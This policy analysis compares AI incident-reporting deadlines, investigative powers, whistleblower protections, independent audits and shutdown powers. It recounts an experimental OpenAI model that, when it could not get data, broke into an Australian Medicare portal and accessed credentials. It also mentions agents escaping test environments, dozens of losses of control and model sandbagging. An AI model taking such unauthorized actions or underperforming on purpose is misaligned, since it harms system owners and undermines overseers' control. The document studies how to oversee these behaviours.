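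Sources disagree about when the Illinois deadline begins to apply. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date, but the National Law Review lists incident reports as starting a year later. The May amendment postpones safety frameworks and audits to 2028 but does not postpone incident reports.

The event that starts the clock matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose engineers spend three weeks arguing about whether odd network traffic means an agent has escaped. Under California's wording, the developer can say it discovered the incident only when the argument ended. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by postponing its conclusion.

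Neither wording helps if nobody looks at the facts. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was assigned to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's account in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorized actions to reach non-public material. It had entered a portal that held aggregate statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records.

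Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* put in order, show how slowly the news traveled:

- **19 June**, Canberra time: the agent breaks into the portal.
- **By 12 August**: OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September**: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.
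- **11 September**: the agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **About 19 September**: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) adds that an inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies had not detected it.

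For up to 54 days, apparently nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government knew about the break-in. Neither a 15-day nor a 48-hour deadline would have produced a report in that period, because the length of the deadline matters only once the developer knows about the breach. The table applies each deadline to the Medicare case, assuming generously that OpenAI learned of the breach no earlier than 12 August.

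| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for California | 48 hours | 14 August |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| *What OpenAI did* | *29 days* | *10 September* |

The comparison is hypothetical, because nobody was injured and none of these rules would have covered the event under the current definitions. The state laws also send reports to state offices rather than to the victim. SB 53 lets California officials share a report with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention the organization whose systems a model has entered. A duty to tell the victim directly, through a monitored contact address, would have helped Services Australia more than a report to California officials.

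OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the breach, which it did by reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. A company that had skipped this review would have had nothing to report. A deadline that starts at discovery therefore places the fewest duties on the developer with the worst monitoring. The obvious remedy is to require developers to monitor their agents, keep the logs and review them on a schedule. A law could also start the clock when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would at least require developers to preserve forensic records, according to the National Law Review.

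The first report may also be wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, meaning passwords and similar secrets. By 29 September, Anews reports, the company was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The change may be innocent, since investigations turn up new facts, but Services Australia needed to know whether to change its passwords. California and Illinois both let a developer file an amended report when it learns more. They should require one, at least when the new facts change what a victim needs to do. The EU's Code is better on this point because it calls for signatories to provide updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

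### What an unsettled definition costs

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a US law of March 2022, shows the risk of setting reporting deadlines before defining what they cover. It gives companies that run critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But neither requirement takes effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule defining which companies and attacks the law covers.

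CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. Industry groups objected that the rule would cover too many companies and too many minor events. The law required a final rule by October 2025, but CISA postponed it to May 2026. Organizations still did not have to meet the 72-hour deadline four years after Congress had agreed on it.

SB 53 avoided this delay by putting the definition in the statute, so developers had a duty to report from the start of 2026. But a bad definition stays in force until legislators change it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not to the definition of "critical safety incident". A legislature could get most of the benefits of both approaches by writing a default definition that applies immediately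 and letting an agency widen it by rule. Developers could then report the clear cases while the agency spent two years deciding the borderline ones.

### Investigations: officials ask the questions

The developer decides what to write in an incident report. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports, but the law gives it no power of its own to demand the logs behind them. To get those logs, the state relies on the general investigative powers of the attorney general.

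The main tool is the subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. Some agencies also issue civil investigative demands, which compel documents and written answers before any lawsuit. The recipient can object that a demand is too broad or that it covers confidential communications with lawyers. If the two sides can't agree, investigators have to ask a court to enforce the demand, which can take months.

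State attorneys general have broad subpoena powers that don't depend on any AI statute. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI for documents that no incident form would have elicited, on subjects ranging from advertising and health data to model sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) lists the subjects, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

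California opened its own investigation after the Hugging Face breach, and around the start of October it subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks more generally. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI looked forward to providing information.

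Six weeks later the state sued, and its complaint describes the cooperation very differently. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

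It is too early to say who is right. Companies often produce documents in batches over several months, so a thin response after six weeks is weak evidence of obstruction. But OpenAI had already reviewed its past runs, and a list of known incidents is much quicker to produce than a huge archive. The inquiry also got OpenAI to admit the 80-odd losses of control to the attorney general's office before any judge was involved.

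The European Commission has a more direct power under the AI Act, which lets it require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information and set a deadline. It can fine a developer for failing to answer, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, without first asking a court to order compliance. If the documents don't show whether the developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. These powers are so new that there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

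All of this depends on officials knowing there is something to ask about. Services Australia, unlike Hugging Face, did not notice its intruder. If the victim notices nothing and the developer keeps quiet, only people working inside the developer can alert an investigator.

### Who can speak up, and to whom?

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish the employee for disclosing this or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure.

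The protection covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to the press or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the company's own incident reports. Illinois does protect reports to its emergency management agency.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where employees can raise concerns anonymously. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the disclosures and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. The quarterly reports would make it hard for a board to use the common excuse that nobody had told it about a problem.

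California's remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case is pending, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover reasonable attorney's fees. The Illinois amendment has similar channels but does not spell out equivalent remedies, and it leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place.

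The biggest gap in SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees whose job is safety. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster may be the first to see agents reaching the internet, but would not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. It helps less if the engineer saw something dangerous but legal, which is quite likely because SB 53 requires so little.

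The definition also excludes contractors and former employees, and the November recommendations would add both, CalMatters reports. Contractors matter because developers hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous behavior. A tester who reports a serious flaw to the state and then gets no further work loses income, just as a fired employee does.

Former employees can often speak more freely, but a company may still be able to pressure them to stay quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity, often worth far more than their salary, if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the provision after the report. The EU's whistleblower rules already cover contractors and former employees, which suggests that California's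 proposal is workable.

### Do rewards bring out more information?

US securities law offers whistleblowers money, but neither SB 53 nor the Illinois amendment does. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

There is decent evidence that this kind of payment works. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC program existed. Employees brought 41% of the frauds to light in health care, against 14% in other industries. An important difference is that health care companies bill the government, and an older law pays people who expose fraud against the government. Industries differ in other ways too, so the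 payments may not explain the whole gap.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to a whistleblower reward law in 2010 with companies that comparable state laws already covered. The probability of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. If that is right, rewards help prevent misconduct as well as uncover it, because managers behave better when they expect an employee to report them.

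Copying the SEC's formula into current AI law would be a mistake, though. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could never exceed the SEC's threshold, and even a 30% share would be at most $300,000. Senior AI researchers can own equity worth many times that, and its value may fall if their report is believed. A state would need larger penalties or a separate fund to offer a meaningful reward. Accounting fraud is also easier to recognize than an inadequate safeguard, so an AI program would probably receive more honest but mistaken reports.

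### Secrets and floods of reports

Developers have reasonable objections to handing over so much information. An incident report may describe training methods that competitors would want to know. A precise account of how an agent escaped could help someone reproduce the attack before others have fixed the same weakness. Developers also have reason to write vaguely if a frank report might later help a plaintiff win damages.

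Developers should be able to file some information confidentially, because a company that does so has much less reason to withhold details. Under SB 53, the public can't use the state's records law to obtain incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or whistleblowers' reports. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and officials must weigh trade secrets and security before they share an incident report with other parts of government. Developers can redact only the documents they publish, such as their safety frameworks. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

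Confidential filing creates a security problem, since a state office that collects information about every frontier developer's weaknesses is an attractive target for spies. Confidentiality also makes the officials harder to supervise, because if a developer reports a serious escape and the state does nothing, the public will probably not find out.

Over-reporting is a more practical worry. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Developers that fear a penalty for failing to report might report every blocked connection and failed test, and an important report could then sit unread for a week. The delay in Services Australia's inbox shows how easily a message can go unread for a day and a half.

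Narrow definitions of a reportable incident reduce the number of reports by excluding most of the useful information. Sorting events by urgency would be better. A developer could report within 48 hours if a model entered someone else's systems, escaped its test environment or disabled its monitoring. Near misses that caused no outside harm could go in a quarterly log, which analysts could search for patterns without treating each entry as an emergency. California already has a quarterly schedule for risk summaries, so the additional paperwork would be modest.

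For now, the public will get only a yearly summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. It will contain anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials will struggle to give specifics without revealing which company was involved.

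## Independent audits of what developers report

Officials who receive an incident report or a quarterly risk summary have only the developer's word that it is accurate and complete. An audit lets someone else examine the evidence behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how independent experts could get secure access to non-public information, verify the developer's safety claims and compare its practices with whatever standards apply. Several of its authors work for organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that already assess AI models and would gain business from an audit requirement. That is a reason to be slightly cautious about their enthusiasm, although they are frank about how much a weak audit misses.

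### How an audit works

An auditor of the invented developer with the nine-in-ten threshold for cyberattacks starts with criteria, meaning the requirements to compare the developer's conduct against. These can come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own framework. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough, so auditors will probably rely heavily on what each company has promised.

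The auditor then needs access to the model, the records and the staff. For the cyberattack test, it should get a version of the model without guardrails, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if someone bypassed the guardrails. Logs show how many attempts the developer actually made, and meeting minutes show who approved the release. Staff can explain where daily practice differs from the written procedure. For a deeper audit, the developer also accounts for its computing power, so that the auditor can spot any large undisclosed training run.

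The law has to spell out this access. An engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), from before the governor signed it, entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The clause doesn't mention interviews or access to models, so a developer could dispute whether it covers them.

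Once the auditor has access, it repeats some of the developer's own tests and runs others that the developer has never seen, so the developer can't have trained its model on the questions. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and an auditor with access to the model's internals can look for signs of it. The auditor should also confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use.

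The developer gets a chance to correct factual errors in the draft findings, and its objections go into the record. The final report should state what the auditor examined, how confident it is and what it could not see. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The developer's board would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary.

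In Illinois, a bad finding has no automatic consequence. The auditor lists the material deviations and recommends improvements, and the attorney general decides whether to sue. According to the National Law Review, a developer can face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, so a signed list of deviations would be useful evidence. Skipping the audit is itself a violation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

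### Did the developer follow its plan, and is the plan any good?

The hypothetical developer would pass an audit of compliance because it followed its own lax framework. The public could then read a signed statement that the developer of a dangerous model had complied. An auditor could fail the developer only by judging the framework itself inadequate.

Illinois asks mostly for the compliance check. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority.

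Lawyers differ on what the Illinois audit covers. Morrison Foerster says it covers the framework requirements, while Levi and colleagues say it covers the Act's obligations in general. The engrossed text supports the narrower reading, because it limits the audit to the section on frameworks and puts the duty to report incidents in another section. If that reading is right, no independent party has to check whether a developer reported every incident it should have. This would be a serious omission, because incidents are what developers have the strongest reason to leave out.

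A federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan goes further. It would require large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization twice a year, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California audit bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The organization would assess whether the developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer complies with the law. ARI's blueprint leaves the judgment of adequacy entirely to the regulator.

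A private evaluator could also publish a nonbinding opinion on adequacy. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, takes roughly this approach. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report and state whether it disagrees with the main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. This seems like a good compromise, because a regulator could use the opinion as a starting point and still make the final decision.

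### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can differ greatly in what they can uncover. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
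| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, test logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
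| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible as of January 2026. Level 4 is meant for situations in which the parties don't trust each other, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

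The Hugging Face breach illustrates the difference between the two lower levels. A level 1 auditor tests one system, typically a product. Such an audit could have cleared OpenAI's public products and missed the internal prototype that took part in the breach, an error Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A level 2 auditor would have asked for incident records and interviewed staff in several departments, and might have heard from the team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May. But the auditor might equally have interviewed a different team, or finished the audit in April.

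SB 315 doesn't specify an assurance level. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier models. The access clause suggests an assurance level near 2, though an auditor could probably satisfy the law with a lower one. Cost is a weak reason to accept a lower level, because even $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer in Illinois.

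### The audits that exist, and those that companies have promised

Only Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, and the first are due in 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them, but the enacted law does not.

California has instead started to organize the auditing profession. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. The July version of one of them, SB 813, created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for checking whether an AI system meets state law, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. Auditors with enough expertise to apply the advanced standards could become independent verification organizations.

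CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell the AI audits that the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry. Newsom has since accelerated the work on both laws. Neither law prevents a frontier developer in California from declining to be audited.

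Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of Anthropic's proposed federal bill, which the company shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each covered developer and its models.

| Arrangement | Does a developer have to take part? | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor judges | Who gets the result |
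|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Compliance and internal controls | The state and the public, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company that wants an audit | Compliance with state law, or an advanced safety standard | The audited company |
| White House Accord | No, but six companies promised to | The company | Whether internal controls work | A committee of the company's board |
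| Anthropic's proposals | Yes, if Congress passes them | The developer | The risk report, the models and the safeguards | The public, and the Commerce Department if a risk is imminent |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Yes, twice a year, if Congress passes it | The developer, from a licensed list | Compliance and adequacy | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The most useful part of Anthropic's draft is probably the requirement that evaluators report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. In Illinois, an auditor delivers its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish it. If the auditor discovers in its first week that agents are escaping from a test environment, the audit clause doesn't require it to warn anyone outside the company.

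Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. Illinois would let developers comply with an equivalent federal system instead of its own, but Morrison Foerster notes that the federal system must include independent audits. A federal override could make that condition irrelevant. The effect on the public would depend on how demanding the federal reviews were.

The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for a long period. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see decisions as people make them, rather than read about them a year later. They could also look at models the company never releases.

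But having evaluators inside the company achieves little by itself. OpenAI's own staff noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, and the test continued. An embedded evaluator who may speak only to the company's managers would be in much the same position. The pledges will be a lot more useful if evaluators can take concerns to a regulator and the company can't remove them for doing so.

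### The company chooses and pays its own auditor

In nearly all of these arrangements, the developer selects the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be agreeable. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR testified that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported.

A charity that charges developers nothing could feel this pressure as strongly as a consulting firm, because both need access to unreleased models to do their work. Developers usually grant that access voluntarily, under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny it access to the next model.

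Illinois prohibits the more obvious conflicts of interest between developers and their auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year without giving a reason.

The prospect of a job with the audited company creates a similar problem. An early draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The legislative summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer, where the pay is much better, could apparently apply the day after signing the report.

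### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured how badly this conflict of interest can distort audits, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

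- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor and could not choose its own.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plants no longer paid them directly.
- Independent teams returned to some plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne particles), when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

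Gujarat already certified its auditors, so certification alone had not kept them honest. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

The same basic incentive applies quite well to AI, since a frontier developer that picks its auditor has the same leverage as a factory owner in Gujarat. The size of the effect is probably different, though. Gujarat's auditors sold a routine service, often cheaply, to hundreds of plants. AI evaluators are few, they publish research under their own names, and a false report could ruin them. But an evaluator that loses OpenAI or Anthropic as a client loses a large share of the whole field, whereas a Gujarati auditor could find other clients.

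Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. A pollution limit is a number, and a second team can measure the same chimney. In an AI audit, a second auditor can rerun a test on a saved copy of the same model, or check whether the logs support what the first auditor wrote. But whether a safeguard was adequate is a judgment, which can't be checked by repeating a measurement. The lesson from Gujarat therefore applies most directly to factual questions about compliance.

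Random assignment also needs adjusting because auditors specialize. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks, so a purely random choice could send a biologist to audit network security. The state could instead rotate developers among the auditors qualified for each kind of risk, or appoint a lead auditor that brings in specialists.

### Which cure fits which problem?

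Licensing addresses incompetence among auditors. The expert panel that advised Newsom recommended that California license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. A registry like AB 1405's is a first step. But licensed auditors still want to be hired again, as Gujarat's experience suggests, so licensing has to be combined with other measures.

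Having the state assign auditors addresses the source of the soft pressure, because a developer can't drop an auditor it didn't choose. The panel suggested that California consider this, and it seems the most valuable of the proposed changes. The law would also have to give the assigned auditor a right of access. Otherwise the developer could still reward a friendly auditor with good information and obstruct a critical one.

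Pooled fees deal with auditors' financial dependence on the developers they audit. A levy on all frontier developers could go into a fund that a regulator or an independent body uses to pay auditors. Anthropic's June framework lists pooled funding as an option. The California panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees would instead fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, and developers would still pay their own auditors.

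Sending regulators the unredacted report prevents a company from using redactions to hide bad findings. Under Illinois's engrossed text, the developer sends the state a redacted copy, and the redactions still apply if officials ask for access to the report. The developer may remove only what it needs to protect, such as trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it decides what qualifies before officials see the report. The full report could stay confidential after officials receive it, because the same text exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests. Illinois could therefore close this gap with little burden on developers.

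Somebody also has to catch auditors who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would accredit AI auditors and inspect their work, and it could have a second auditor repeat some audits, which is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

### Objections to compulsory audits

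The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups have called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". In opposing AB 1405, they argued that it lacked standard procedures, rules for professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They exaggerated only somewhat. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. They thought these organizations could not meet universal demand for the highest assurance levels, but that broad coverage at the lower levels was probably achievable.

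The shortage of auditors is a better reason to phase audits in, as Illinois is doing, than to wait for the profession to mature, because few people will train as AI auditors while hardly anyone has to hire one. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations at least where they can find qualified evaluators. That exception is reasonable for now, but a developer that dislikes scrutiny has little reason to search hard for an evaluator.

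Capability tests are another weak point. Evaluators use different scenarios and scoring systems, so their results are hard to compare, and they rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model. Even skilled evaluators can establish only that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst behavior they found. The Chamber of Commerce also doubts that SB 813's seven commissioners could have the expertise to set standards for so many uses of AI. But auditors can answer many questions without a capability test, such as whether someone investigated an alert, whether a test environment had a route to the internet, and whether managers followed their own release procedure. Audits could start with these questions while testing methods improve.

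Developers also worry, with good reason, that spies could steal model weights or a list of unfixed weaknesses from an auditor. The engrossed Illinois text lets developers require auditors to work on company premises and restrict copying or note-taking. Researchers are also developing technical protections. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to document a finding that the developer disputes, so a regulator should be able to overrule security measures that make the audit pointless.

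The hardest objection to answer is that audits can create false confidence. Customers may treat a clean report as proof of safety even if the auditor spent only three weeks on one product. The report also goes out of date quickly, because a developer can give a model new tools or loosen a filter the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when something important changes, and that every report state its scope and assurance level. The public summary should include both, because someone who reads only that a developer "substantially complied" will assume the auditor looked at everything.

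## The power to delay, restrict or shut down a model

Even if an auditor finds that a model is dangerous and tells everyone who ought to know, the model can keep running unless someone orders it stopped. If the law gives nobody else the power to do that, the decision stays with the company, which loses revenue by stopping.

### When is a halt worth its cost?

A simple rule is to halt a model when the probability of harm, *p*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *H*, exceeds the cost of halting, *C*:

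*p* × *H* > *C*.

If a disaster would cost $10 billion and a halt would cost $100 million, the threshold for halting is a 1% chance of disaster ($100 million divided by $10 billion). That is far below the probability at which most people would call a disaster likely.

The same rule gives a higher threshold for a developer that considers only its own money. The developer bears nearly all of the cost of halting but often only part of the harm, since some victims never sue and a bankrupt company can't pay. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, it stops only when the probability exceeds 10%. The cost of halting also tends to rise with a model's abilities, because customers pay most for the strongest model and a pause gives rivals time to catch up. If that cost rises to $500 million, the developer's threshold becomes 50%, compared with 5% for society as a whole. A voluntary promise to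 stop is therefore weakest for the most capable models, which are often the most dangerous.

Nobody can measure the probability precisely, so it matters a great deal who decides. Suppose a company's safety team thinks the risk from a model is probably about 0.2%, but sees a 20% chance that its tests missed something and the true risk is 5%. The average is 1.16%, which is above the threshold, so the team should recommend a halt even though it thinks the true risk is probably well below the threshold. The head of the product division looks at the same tests and puts the chance of a missed problem at 15%. Her average is 0.92%, which is below the threshold, so the model stays on. Neither estimate is unreasonable, so a developer can get the answer it prefers by choosing who decides.

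Giving the decision to an official replaces the developer's bias with other biases. Officials may halt models too readily, because the public blames them for disasters but rarely for delaying a useful product. A government that sees AI as a race with China may halt models too rarely. But an official doesn't lose revenue by halting a model, and the developer can't cancel the order when a competitor gets close. The developer's safety team also gains some leverage, because managers know that an outsider could overrule them.

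ARI wants developers to make most of these decisions in advance by writing the conditions for stopping development or deployment into their safety frameworks. This is sensible, because a developer that commits to a stopping point months ahead doesn't yet know what it would lose by stopping. Emergency orders would then cover dangers that nobody had thought to include.

### Release gates, and whether Washington already has one

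A release gate bars a developer from releasing a model until the model meets some condition, such as passing a test or getting an official's approval. The deployment ban that New York's governor negotiated out of the RAISE Act was a release gate. The developer has to show that the model qualifies, and the model stays unreleased until then. With an emergency order, the model keeps running until an official has enough evidence to issue the order.

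ARI claims that the Trump administration is already preventing releases "regularly" and on "unspecified criteria". There is evidence for a weaker claim. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the federal government order a model shut down, said that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced cyber capabilities (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*). Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, so the department needed no AI safety law to do this. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the restriction as temporary.

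In June 2026, President Trump also signed an executive order that lets the government assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before public release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. The power to assess a system does not include the power to block its release, although a company that needs the government's goodwill may act as if it did.

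The government has held back new models at least once, but it is harder to claim that it does so "regularly" from one episode involving a single company. The complaint about criteria seems fair, since "advanced cyber capabilities" explains the restriction but doesn't specify what level of capability would trigger another one. A published threshold would at least let developers test their models against it before they spend money on a launch.

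### Five versions of the power

Three of the powers below are proposals for US federal law, and one is a proposal for California. Only the European Commission's power already exists. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request.

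| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Does it bind before a court rules? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's proposal | Imminent threat of catastrophe, or serious risk of losing human control | State officials | Yes | Officials lift it once the danger passes, or a court suspends it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk that damage will exceed $1 billion, or that over 50 people will die or suffer serious injuries | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | No | Presumably when the judge lifts it |
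| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed kind of incident has occurred | The secretary of homeland security | Yes | No expiry date; the secretary or an appeals court can end it |
| ARI's blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior federal officials in offices named by the law | Yes | After 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
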